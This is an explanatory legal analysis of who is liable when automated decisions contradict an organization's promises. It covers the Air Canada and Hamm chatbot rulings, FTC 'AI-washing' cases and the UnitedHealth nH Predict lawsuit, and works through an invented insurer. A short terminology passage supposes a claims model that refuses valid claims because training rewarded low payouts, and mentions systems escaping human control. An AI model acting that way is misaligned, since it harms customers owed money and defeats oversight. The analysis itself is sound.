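# Assigning Blame When Automated Decisions Contradict an Organization's Promises

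## Background: the output, the promise and the harm

Companies, hospitals and public agencies use automated systems to answer questions, score applicants and decide claims. They also tell people that a doctor makes the final decision, that the tool is 98% accurate, or that the model is safe. Sometimes a system doesn't behave as described, and someone is harmed as a result. The fault may lie in the system's output, in what the organization said about the system, in the work of whoever was responsible for checking, or in several of these.

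### Moffatt v. Air Canada

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the support chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices that the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the later small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, reproduces the chatbot's reply, which said that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page whose policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Emails with the airline continued into February, when an employee admitted that the chatbot had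 given "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said that the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt did not receive a refund.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. The "separate legal entity" wording is Rivers's summary of an argument that the airline hardly explained, though commentators have since attributed the wording to the airline. He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the website, and the airline is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also had not explained why the linked page deserved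 more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.

Rivers decided the case as negligent misrepresentation and found all five of its elements: the speaker owes the listener a duty of care, the statement is untrue or misleading, the speaker made it carelessly, the listener reasonably relied on it, and the reliance led to a loss. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 and should have paid C$979.48, so the damages were C$650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the award to C$812.02.

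The decision does not establish what technology the chatbot used, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about it. *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, in the Canadian Bar Association's National Magazine, later quoted an airline spokesperson as saying that the chatbot was developed before generative AI became available. That would rule out a modern language model, though not every kind of machine learning. *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot* (Sookman, 2024) concludes that the ruling affirms old law on programmed machines and offers no insight into how courts will treat AI. As early as 1972, a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued.

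A German court has since ruled on a chatbot whose operator did call it AI. Aesthetify, a company that sells cosmetic treatments, has a chatbot on its website for patients' questions. On 3 April 2025 someone asked it whether the firm's two managing directors, doctors who appear on television as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered yes and offered an appointment. Neither doctor has completed any specialist training, and two further answers gave them specialist titles that do not exist in Germany. Such claims had never appeared on the firm's own web pages. In a judgment of 12 May 2026, published by the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the company to stop making them or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

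### Terms

Both disputes began with an *output*, which is anything an automated system produces in a case: a score, a recommendation, a decision, an answer or an action. The chatbot's sentence about 90 days is an example. A *promise* is any statement by people in an organization about how its system works or who decides, such as "a doctor decides your claim". It can appear in a contract, an advertisement, a product name or a safety policy. People inside the organization can tell the two apart much more easily than a customer can. Ruden, in *A Legal Analysis of the Air Canada A.I. Chatbot Decision*, argues that the chatbot's reply could have counted as a contractual offer, which Moffatt accepted by buying the tickets. On that view, an output can bind a company just as a promise can.

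The *developer* is the organization that builds the model or tool, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it on its customers, patients, staff or citizens. Aesthetify says the chatbot it deployed was developed by an outside firm, Curia Consulting. Google fills both roles for AI Overviews, the generated summaries that accompany its search results. On 28 May 2026 a Munich court held Google directly liable for summaries that falsely linked publishers to subscription traps and fraud. Under the headnotes to the decision (LG München I, 2026), such summaries count as the search operator's own content. Google said it would appeal, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Cases are easier when one company fills both roles. In *Air Canada chatbot case highlights AI liability risks*, Pinsent Masons lawyers expect courts to start with the company that uses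 the tool, and expect more difficulty when another company built it.

A *human check* is a person's review of an output before it takes effect, such as a nurse comparing an automated dose recommendation with the patient's chart. It works only if the person can detect an error and has the power to reverse it. Neither Air Canada's chatbot nor Aesthetify's had a human check, and their replies went straight to the customer.

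Faults in the model itself come in two kinds. In an *alignment failure*, the model pursues or favours something other than what its developer intended, although it could have done the intended thing. For example, a claims model may be able to tell valid claims from invalid ones but tend to refuse claims because its training rewarded low payouts. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex, similarly counts a model as misaligned if it was capable of the output the user preferred but gave a different one. In a *capability error*, the model attempts the intended task but gets it wrong, as when it misreads a handwritten date on a medical certificate. *Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes such wrong answers from misalignment.

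Not everyone uses the words this way. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes several ideals that are all called "alignment". One concerns the danger from highly competent systems that escape human control, while another covers harms that can also come from incompetence. A court that hears an expert call a model "misaligned" would do well to ask which sense the expert means.

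The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For this reason, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts harms into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and for mistakes it recommends standard safety engineering such as testing. But a single bad output rarely reveals which kind of fault produced it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) found that models' errors become less consistent as their chains of reasoning and action grow longer, and concludes that advanced systems on complex tasks will probably fail in ways that fit no stable goal. One wrongful refusal therefore gives an investigator little basis for saying what goal the model was pursuing, and a pattern across many cases is better evidence.

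Finally, a *deployment failure* is harm that comes from how people use, check, describe or release a model, whatever the model's quality. For example, the Hamm judges reasoned that patients choosing a cosmetic surgeon obviously want to know about qualifications, so a careful business would have foreseen the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot did not answer it falsely. The judges thought this a reasonable demand because the problem had been so easy to fix. After the consumer association's warning letter, the company had an instruction and a keyword filter added, and the false answers stopped. The made-up titles look like a capability error, and launching the chatbot without these safeguards was a deployment failure.

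### Causing, being blamed, being liable, having to answer

The question "who is responsible?" combines at least four questions, though people often treat it as one. Different parties can be responsible depending on which question is being asked.

An act causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call such an act a but-for cause, and one harm can have several. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare, so the chatbot's reply was a cause of the loss. The airline's decision to put the chatbot on its site was also a cause, and arguably so was Moffatt's not reading the linked page.

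Blame is a judgement that someone acted badly, and causing harm is not enough to justify it. Rivers found that Moffatt acted reasonably in relying on the chatbot, whatever the linked page contained. People can also blame the wrong thing. National Magazine noted that one American news outlet wrote of Air Canada's "AI chatbot", which draws attention to a technology that may not have been involved.

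Legal liability depends on what a particular rule requires. Moffatt had to prove carelessness and a loss. The Hamm court needed no evidence that any patient had come to harm, because the German statute covers misleading statements that are apt to lead consumers into a decision they would not otherwise have made. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the two rulings together may point to a trend of holding companies "effectively" strictly liable, that is, liable without proof of carelessness, for what their chatbots tell customers. That is formally wrong about Moffatt, where negligence was one of the five elements, but closer to what happened in practice. Sookman complains that the tribunal gave almost no reasons for finding the airline negligent, and that Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. California's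 AB 316, enacted in 2025, separates liability from causation in another way, by barring defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm" while still letting them bring evidence on causation and on how much of the fault belongs to others.

Answering for a harm means explaining what happened and producing the records, and the duty to do so can arise before anyone has settled who is to blame. Air Canada did this badly. It did not describe its chatbot, relied on the terms of a tariff without filing the relevant part, and offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, though it was best placed to know. Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 each way.

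An organization can be accountable for a system that nobody in it fully understands. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues from the German rulings that a company's board need not understand every output to be accountable for it, as long as the board can control the system. The Hamm judges reasoned similarly. They accepted that outsiders could not trace how the chatbot reached its answers, but held the company responsible for them because it had decided to run the chatbot and could set limits on it.

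### An invented insurer

The facts of the real cases are incomplete, so an invented case is useful for working through the steps. Suppose a travel insurer (the deployer) buys a claims tool from a software company (the developer). The insurer promises its customers that "a trained adjuster reviews every refusal". It receives 10,000 claims a year. The tool recommends refusing 2,000 of them, 1,600 rightly and 400 wrongly. Adjusters catch 100 of the errors, so 300 wrong refusals reach customers.

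The same invented figures can look good or bad depending on who presents them. If the tool makes no mistakes on the 8,000 claims it passes for payment, it is right on 9,600 of 10,000 claims, and its developer could advertise 96% accuracy. But one in five of its recommended refusals is wrong. If the adjusters reverse none of the correct refusals, customers receive 1,900 refusals, and roughly one in six of those is wrong.

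In any refusal, the output is either right or wrong, and the promise of a review is either true or false. This gives four combinations, shown here for the invented insurer.

| | Promise true: an adjuster reviewed the refusal | Promise false: no adjuster reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Output right | The customer is disappointed, but the insurer has done what it undertook to do. | The refusal is correct, and the insurer has still misled the customer about how it was made. |
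| Output wrong | The customer loses money owed, and the adjuster missed the error or could not reverse it. | The customer loses money owed and never got the review that might have prevented it. |

People tend to overlook that a false promise of review can influence a customer's choices even when the refusal is correct. For example, a customer of the invented insurer might cancel a trip for a reason that the policy plainly excludes. The tool recommends refusal, as a careful adjuster would have, and no adjuster opens the file. She may have picked this insurer over a cheaper one because of the promised review, or she may decide not to appeal because she believes that a trained person has already looked at her papers. A claim like Moffatt's would probably fail because she had suffered no loss, unless she could prove that she had paid extra for the review. The promise could still breach a rule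 like the one in Hamm, which is based on the effect a statement is likely to have on consumers' decisions. An audit that counts only wrong refusals would miss her case, since her file is among the 1,600 that the tool got right.

When an insurer wrongly refuses a claim and its promise of review is also false, the missing review may explain only part of the loss. The plaintiffs in Lokken v. UnitedHealth, a US lawsuit over an insurer's use of an algorithm, complain of both problems. The invented insurer's adjusters catch only one error in four. If that rate held for the files they skipped, most of the customers whose claims were wrongly refused would have lost their money even with the promised review.

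To find out who is at fault for the 300 wrong refusals, an investigator first establishes what the insurer promised, in what words and to whom. The investigator then identifies who or what made each decision, checks whether the adjusters could have caught and reversed an error, and separates faults in the tool from faults in how the insurer used it. The insurer and the developer will have excuses, perhaps a disclaimer or the claim that nobody is responsible, and these need testing before a court divides liability among developer, deployer, user and victim. Whoever assigns the shares also has to correct for the predictable mistakes people make when assigning blame. If the organization under review is itself an AI developer, its safety promises need the same scrutiny as the insurer's promise about adjusters.

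## Establish what the organization promised

### Collecting the statements

Organizations often make the same promise in several places, and the wording may differ each time. The invented insurer's sentence about trained adjusters might appear in an advertisement, on the page where customers buy a policy, in the policy itself and in the letter refusing a claim. An investigator should collect every version and note who published it, when, and which customers would have seen it before making a choice. The timing matters because the advertisement could have influenced which policy a customer bought, while the refusal letter came too late for that but could influence whether she appeals.

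Web pages change, so the investigator needs dated copies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, used such copies against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), includes captures of the company's website from October 2023 and April 2024. It alleges that Workado made its accuracy claims about the tool from at least November 2022 to about June 2024.

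Spoken statements count too. In a 2026 case about marketing services, the FTC relied on sales pitches and answers to customers' questions as well as written materials. Product names, such as Tesla's "Autopilot", also belong in the collection because a name may be the only description a customer remembers.

### How US law reads a promise

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) defines a representation, omission or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, which means likely to affect what consumers choose or do about the product. As in the Hamm case, nobody has to prove that a particular customer was fooled.

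The FTC reads a statement as a reasonable member of its audience would, so it judges a claim aimed at terminally ill patients by how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. A company isn't liable for every odd misreading, and the FTC gives the example of the few people who might think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But when a statement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. Customers of the invented insurer could reasonably take "reviews every refusal" to mean that the adjuster reads the claim and can change the result. If adjusters only scroll through a list of refusals and approve them in bulk, the insurer can't excuse the statement by saying that this is what it meant by "reviews".

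The FTC considers the overall impression of an advertisement or course of dealing more than any single sentence. Accurate text further down may not correct a false headline, since many people read only the headline. Fine print may not correct it either, so a disclaimer in the policy terms would be a weak defense of the insurer's advertisement. A company that makes first contact through a deceptive claim may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before buying.

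Leaving something out can also mislead. Suppose adjusters do open every file but cannot overrule the tool. The insurer's sentence would be literally true but would omit the fact customers most need to know.

The FTC presumes that a claim is material, meaning that it matters to consumers, if it is express or concerns safety, cost or how well a product works. For other claims, it may want evidence, such as a survey, credible testimony, or proof that products with the advertised feature cost more than similar products without it. It generally ignores obvious exaggeration that ordinary customers don't take seriously. "The friendliest claims team in travel" would probably count as exaggeration, but "98% accurate" is a checkable factual claim.

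### Evidence before the claim

A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before it publishes the claim. This duty is called substantiation, and the FTC (1984) reasoned that anyone who makes such a claim implies that they have reason to believe it. If an advertisement refers to tests, the company must have those tests. If it mentions no particular evidence, the amount needed depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of getting the evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

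Evidence gathered afterwards doesn't undo the violation, but the FTC may consider it when deciding whether to bring a case, whether the original evidence was adequate, or how broad an order should be. A company that guessed 98% and turned out to be right has still broken the rule, although the FTC often wouldn't bring a case.

An investigator checking an advertised figure should ask whether it is true and what evidence the company had on file the day it published the advertisement. Because the insurer's promise says "every," its files would need to include logs showing that adjusters opened every refusal.

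### How a contract claim differs

In a claim for breach of contract, the court asks what the words of the agreement required and whether the insurer did it. If the policy promises a review by a trained adjuster, skipping the review is a breach even if the customer never read that clause. If the promise appears only in an advertisement, and the policy allows the insurer to assess claims "by any suitable method", a contract claim is much harder to win. The deception claim is still available, because the FTC reads the advertisement and the policy together.

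Contract and deception claims overlap, since under the FTC's 1983 statement, failing to perform services promised by contract can be deceptive. Customers can sue on their own contracts but not under Section 5, so a misled customer has to rely on state consumer law or a claim like Moffatt's for negligent misrepresentation.

### Accuracy figures: Workado and Pieces

Since 2024 the FTC has brought cases over "AI-washing", meaning false or exaggerated claims about a product's AI. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counted thirteen by May 2026. The companies discussed here all settled, so no court tested the allegations at trial.

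Workado advertised that its AI Content Detector could tell human from AI-written text "with 98.3% accuracy". It also told customers that the tool was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC, Workado had not built or trained the underlying model, and had not tested it on the kinds of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online under a name that included "academic-detector". They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% figure came from their test on academic text, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and other everyday writing.

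The students had also published their results for non-academic text, and these were much worse.

| Texts | Share classified correctly | Errors per 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Any text, as Workado advertised | 98% | 20 |
| Non-academic, a mix of human and AI-written (best result) | 74.5% | 255 |
| Non-academic, AI-written only | 53.2% | 468 |

The advertising implied that the tool would make 20 errors in 1,000 pieces of AI-written marketing copy, but it would have made about 470. When the FTC announced the case, it gave 53% as the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content" without saying that the figure covered only AI-written texts, so a reader could easily conclude that the tool was also wrong about nearly half of all human writing.

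That was probably not so. The FTC did not give the proportions of the mixed test. If 500 of 1,000 texts were AI-written and the tool missed them at the same rate as before, it would have missed 234, leaving only 21 errors among the 500 human texts. On those assumptions, the tool let through almost half of the AI-written text but rarely flagged human writing. The FTC wrote that the tool would do "barely better than a coin toss" for marketers checking whether their AI-written copy would be detected, which is a fair comparison. It would mislead a teacher worried about accusing an honest student, because a coin toss would flag half of the honest students.

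The FTC voted 3-0 to approve a final order against Workado. The company must already have competent and reliable evidence for any claim it makes about how well its detectors work, and must keep that evidence. It must also email eligible customers about the settlement and file compliance reports. The FTC did not accuse the students of anything, and they had published accurate results for their model. It accused Workado, the deployer, of advertising a result from one kind of text as if it applied to another.

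Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries from patients' records, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%. A hallucination is output that is incorrect or misleading. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. In 2024 the state's attorney general concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have violated Texas consumer law, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Under the settlement, Pieces must explain clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The company denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its rate accurately.

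The public accounts of the settlement give no measured rate to compare with the advertised one, so the evidence that Pieces made a false promise is weaker than in Workado's case. A rate of 0.001% is one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no critical hallucinations. They would also need a definition of "critical" that two doctors would apply the same way. Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries by then, and if the rate applied to each summary, fewer than 54 of them should have contained a critical hallucination.

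Pieces made its claims to hospitals, and the patients whose records it summarized had probably never heard of the company. If one of those patients were harmed, the investigator would have to ask what the hospital's staff had relied on and whether they checked less carefully because of the figure.

### Claims that software can replace people

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". It promised "ironclad" demand letters and a tool that would check a small business's website for legal violations. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its service performed at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its quality. In January 2022, DoNotPay's chief executive promised the State Bar of California that the company would drop the "robot lawyer" claim, but it kept making the claim, according to the FTC complaint quoted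 by Techdirt. A broken promise like this to a regulator is good evidence that the company knew of the problem. To settle the case, DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reported that the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

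Evolv sells AI-powered security scanners to schools. The FTC alleged that the company had promised its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, and require less labor than metal detectors. Government Technology reported that the FTC found the scanners had missed weapons in several schools, including a knife later used in a stabbing, and had flagged laptops, binders and water bottles. According to MyChesCo's *FTC Targets Evolv Technologies Over Alleged False Claims About AI Security Scanners*, the school made its scanner more sensitive after the stabbing, which led to a 50% false alarm rate. Evolv also advised schools to add conveyor belts, which undercut its claim about labor.

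Evolv might have been able to keep each of its promises separately. A more sensitive scanner finds more knives but also stops more laptops, and a less sensitive one finds fewer of both, so a school that adjusted the settings to get one promised benefit lost some of the other. An investigator should therefore test a company's promises together, at a single setting. ConsumerAffairs' *FTC sues Evolv over claims about its AI-powered security system* reports that the settlement banned Evolv from making false claims about its scanners' performance and let certain schools cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. In the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, Evolv neither admits nor denies the allegations.

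Air AI claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives, but much of the FTC's case concerned money. The company allegedly told buyers that they would earn back tens of thousands of dollars within days or months and promised refunds to those who did not. According to the FTC, customers often failed to recover what they had paid, some lost as much as $250,000, and the company rarely honored its refund guarantee. In March 2026, Air AI and its owners agreed to a ban on selling business opportunities and an $18 million judgment. Because they could not pay, the FTC suspended most of that sum and required only $50,000, so winning such a case may not compensate the people who believed the promise.

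Growth Cave promised that its software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" of setting up and running an online course. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) summarizes the evidence that users still had to upload advertisements, set appointments and enter messages by hand. The FTC resolved the case in January 2026 with proposed orders that bar the defendants from misrepresenting that a product will use AI to increase revenue or efficiency.

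The invented insurer makes the opposite kind of promise, advertising a person where a machine may be doing the work. Under the FTC's test, the question is still whether the statement would mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices, and many people would care whether a person had looked at their claim.

In the "Active Listening" case, announced in May 2026, the advertised technology did not exist. Cox Media Group and two smaller firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, told small businesses that an algorithm listened to conversations near people's smart devices and used them to place local advertisements. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the companies were reselling email lists at a large markup. The companies also claimed that consumers had opted in, when consumers had at most clicked through apps' compulsory terms. Cox agreed to pay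 $880,000 and the smaller firms $25,000 each, and the FTC (2026) made the orders final on 27 August. No model's output could have been at fault, so the businesses' entire loss came from the promise.

### The limit: Rytr

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant whose features included generating customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC accused it of an unfair practice and of giving users the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive consumers. Rytr accepted an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews. In December 2025 the FTC set that order aside.

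The FTC's 2024 complaint against Rytr concerned the harm subscribers might cause by publishing fake reviews. It did not accuse Rytr of misleading the subscribers themselves about what the tool could do. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners accepted that a supplier can be liable for deception by others in at least three situations: when it provides deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the product to break the law. They found that the complaint fitted none of these. The complaint acknowledged that the tool had a legitimate use, drafting a review for the user to edit, and did not allege that anyone had published a false review. The commissioners also thought that the complaint's theory of liability would condemn makers of pencils and printers, and that the original order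 unduly burdened AI innovation, which the White House had told the agency to avoid.

The argument against the reversal is that Rytr's review feature was much less like a pencil than the commissioners suggested. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* recounts that the 2024 majority believed the feature's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews. It generated convincing text from minimal input, and some subscribers had made tens of thousands of reviews. (The 2025 order puts it at "hundreds or even thousands".) Nobody has honest opinions about that many products. Unlike a pencil maker, Rytr had records showing these volumes, which gave it at least some reason to know that subscribers were producing fake reviews.

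Still, the 2024 complaint did have a gap. A marketing agency might have been drafting reviews for its clients' real customers to correct, and the FTC could have tested that explanation by tracing some of the reviews to where they appeared. Also, no one argued against the 2025 decision. Rytr consented to it, and Andrew Ferguson, one of the two commissioners who made it, had dissented from the original order.

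The FTC still brings cases against suppliers when they helped write the promise. It brought a "means and instrumentalities" count against MindSift and 1010 Digital Works for giving Cox misleading sales material. DLA Piper thinks this was the first such count since the Rytr decision and that it fits the first of the three accepted situations. By the same reasoning, the developer of the hypothetical claims tool would be exposed to such a count if it gave the insurer a brochure promising customers that adjusters review every refusal, knowing the tool could issue refusals without them. Merely selling a tool that an insurer could run without adjusters would probably not be enough.

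*A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes a draft FTC policy statement of July 2026 under which incorrect AI outputs do not by themselves violate Section 5. A company may still deceive people if it misstates how likely errors are, or if the errors result from its decision to pursue goals users would not reasonably expect. Under the draft, an insurer that had its tool tuned to reduce payouts and then described it as an impartial assessor could be liable for deception. The FTC also treats AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they implicitly promise, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* (2026).

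### Measuring the harm done by the promise

A false promise can add to the harm from a wrong output. Suppose the invented insurer's refusal letters falsely state that a trained adjuster has reviewed the claim. Of the 300 customers wrongly refused, 30 appeal and win. Without that statement, 90 would have appealed and won. The other 60 gave up because they assumed an expert had already considered their papers.

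The promise therefore accounts for 90 − 30 = 60 of the 270 wrong refusals that still stand. The other 210 would have stood whatever the letter said. This matches the FTC's 1983 definition, under which injury exists if consumers "would have chosen differently but for the deception". The tool's error is also a but-for cause of those 60, because a correct output would have left nothing to appeal. Adding the 60 to the 270 would count the same customers twice.

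The figure of 90 is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what customers would have done after a different letter. The best evidence would come from an experiment in which the insurer left the sentence out of letters to a random group of customers. An independent adjuster would then recheck the refusals in both groups to find the wrong ones. If 30% of wrongly refused customers won on appeal without the sentence and 10% won with it, then out of 300 such customers, an estimated 90 would win without the sentence and 30 with it. Comparing appeals before and after the insurer introduced the sentence is easier but less reliable, since the appeal form or the mix of claims may have changed at the same time.

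How much the insurer owes depends partly on whether an adjuster opened each customer's file. If an adjuster did open it and missed the error, the letter was true. It may still have discouraged the customer from appealing, but it did not deceive her, so the harm from a false promise is limited to customers whose files nobody opened.

The other is the legal basis of the claim. Damages for a false statement generally aim to put the customer where she would have been without it, and that comparison produces the 60. Contract damages aim to put her where she would have been if the insurer had kept its promise. Since the hypothetical adjusters catch one error in four, keeping the promise would have corrected the decision for about a quarter of the wrongly refused customers whose files nobody opened. Some of them would also have won on appeal after an honest letter, and the insurer should pay them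 only once.

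## Find out who or what made the decision

Once an investigator knows that an organization promised that a person would make a decision, the next step is to find out whether a person did. The deployer can usually name someone, because somebody signed the letter or clicked "approve", but it is harder to establish what that person contributed. An undecided US lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, now depends almost entirely on this question.

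### The tool and the plan documents in Lokken

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. An affiliate of UnitedHealthcare insured him through a Medicare Advantage plan, a private alternative to the US government's health insurance for older people. The plan paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, according to industry critic Wendell Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other patients' families are suing UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay.

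naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. Its database covers about six million people. The output is therefore a forecast, such as a number of days in a nursing facility, and someone still has to turn it into a decision to stop paying.

UnitedHealth told members in its plan documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions on the health care services you ...". The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict instead of physicians, and that employees had to follow the tool's estimates or risk losing their jobs.

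The sentence in the plan is somewhat ambiguous. naviHealth's care coordinators are nurses, physical therapists and other licensed professionals, who could well count as clinical staff. If a nurse refused care without consulting a doctor, a court would have to decide whether "and" means both clinical staff and doctors must take part. UnitedHealth hasn't had to rely on this ambiguity, because it says doctors make all the refusals.

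### Why two claims survived

The plaintiffs made seven state-law claims, and UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss them all. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let two go ahead, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side of what the contract was meant to give them. He dismissed the other five because the federal Medicare Act preempts them, meaning it displaces state law on subjects its own standards cover.

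Those standards cover which services a plan must pay for and how it must decide. To rule on the insurance bad faith claim, Tunheim would have had to judge whether the refusals and the use of nH Predict to make them were reasonable. He would also have had to work out what payments patients were owed for the unjust enrichment claim, and apply state standards of reasonableness to the same decisions for the claims under Oregon, Minnesota and California statutes. For the contract claims, he needed only to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had written. He later confirmed that these claims are limited to breaches of the plan documents' terms.

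The lawsuit survived because UnitedHealth had stated in its documents who decides. Without that promise, the plaintiffs would probably have had no claim left in this court, even if the tool had been wrong about all of them.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's four-level appeals process, which patients must normally do before suing. The plaintiffs alleged that UnitedHealth sent new refusals to patients who won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process so that no one could reach a court. At this stage of the case, he had to take such allegations as true.

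### What UnitedHealth must hand over

The next dispute was over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. UnitedHealth wanted to start with the narrow question of whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, and in her *Order* of 9 March 2026 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota), she went through seven categories of documents and information.

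| Category | What Elkins granted | What she refused |
|---|---|---|
| Policies for claims after a hospital stay | Policies, procedures and training for skilled nursing facilities; documents discussing or analyzing nH Predict | Documents on compliance with accepted medical standards; policies for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, where naviHealth does not use the tool |
| Development and use of nH Predict | How it works, its goals and expected benefits, who built it, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
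| Acquisition and finances | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and the projected savings | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Government investigations into AI and these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors who make care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
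| Oversight | The AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff who issued notices ending coverage | Those involved for 300 members of the proposed class, and everyone who trained staff to use the tool | Names for the whole class, which would have meant thousands of employees |

The distinction Elkins made within the second category is the most useful one for other investigators. The plaintiffs may read a memo about what naviHealth wanted the tool to achieve, but not the code that calculates the number of days. She was not persuaded that the code and data were relevant to a contract claim. They mostly are not, because investigators can determine whether physicians made the decisions without knowing whether the model was accurate. If a doctor signed whatever nH Predict estimated, UnitedHealth broke its promise even where the estimate was right.

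An investigator can therefore often work out who decided without hiring a machine learning expert or winning a dispute over trade secrets. Staff manuals, pay schemes and savings forecasts are cheaper to obtain and easier to read. They can't show that the tool was any good, but this step doesn't require that.

Accuracy may matter again when the court calculates damages. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) describes one measure as a "price premium", the extra amount members paid for a review process that they allegedly did not get. The invented insurer's customer would have to prove this loss if the insurer was right to refuse her, and it does not depend on how often the tool was wrong. The plaintiffs also claim, as an alternative, compensation for the breach itself. A family seeking the cost of refused care would presumably have to show that a physician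 would have approved the care if one had actually made the decision.

### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth says the promise was true. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of staff. About 2,000 care coordinators may approve care but not refuse it. When a coordinator cannot tell whether care is medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, all licensed physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient "without relying on nH Predict". UnitedHealth says the tool is meant to help staff and families prepare for discharge, for instance by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment.

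This is more detailed than what UnitedHealth had told the court before. According to Tunheim's 2025 ruling, the company denied "any use of nH Predict", probably meaning that it didn't use the tool to make coverage decisions.

Even by the company's account, the tool could influence refusals. Coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, although UnitedHealth says they set the schedule by their own clinical judgment. Two patients in the same condition might have forecasts of 14 and 24 days. If the coordinator schedules each review for the forecast date, the first patient could lose coverage ten days earlier. A physician would have made both decisions, perhaps without seeing a forecast. The sentence in the plan would be literally true, even though the tool had affected how long each patient's care was paid for.

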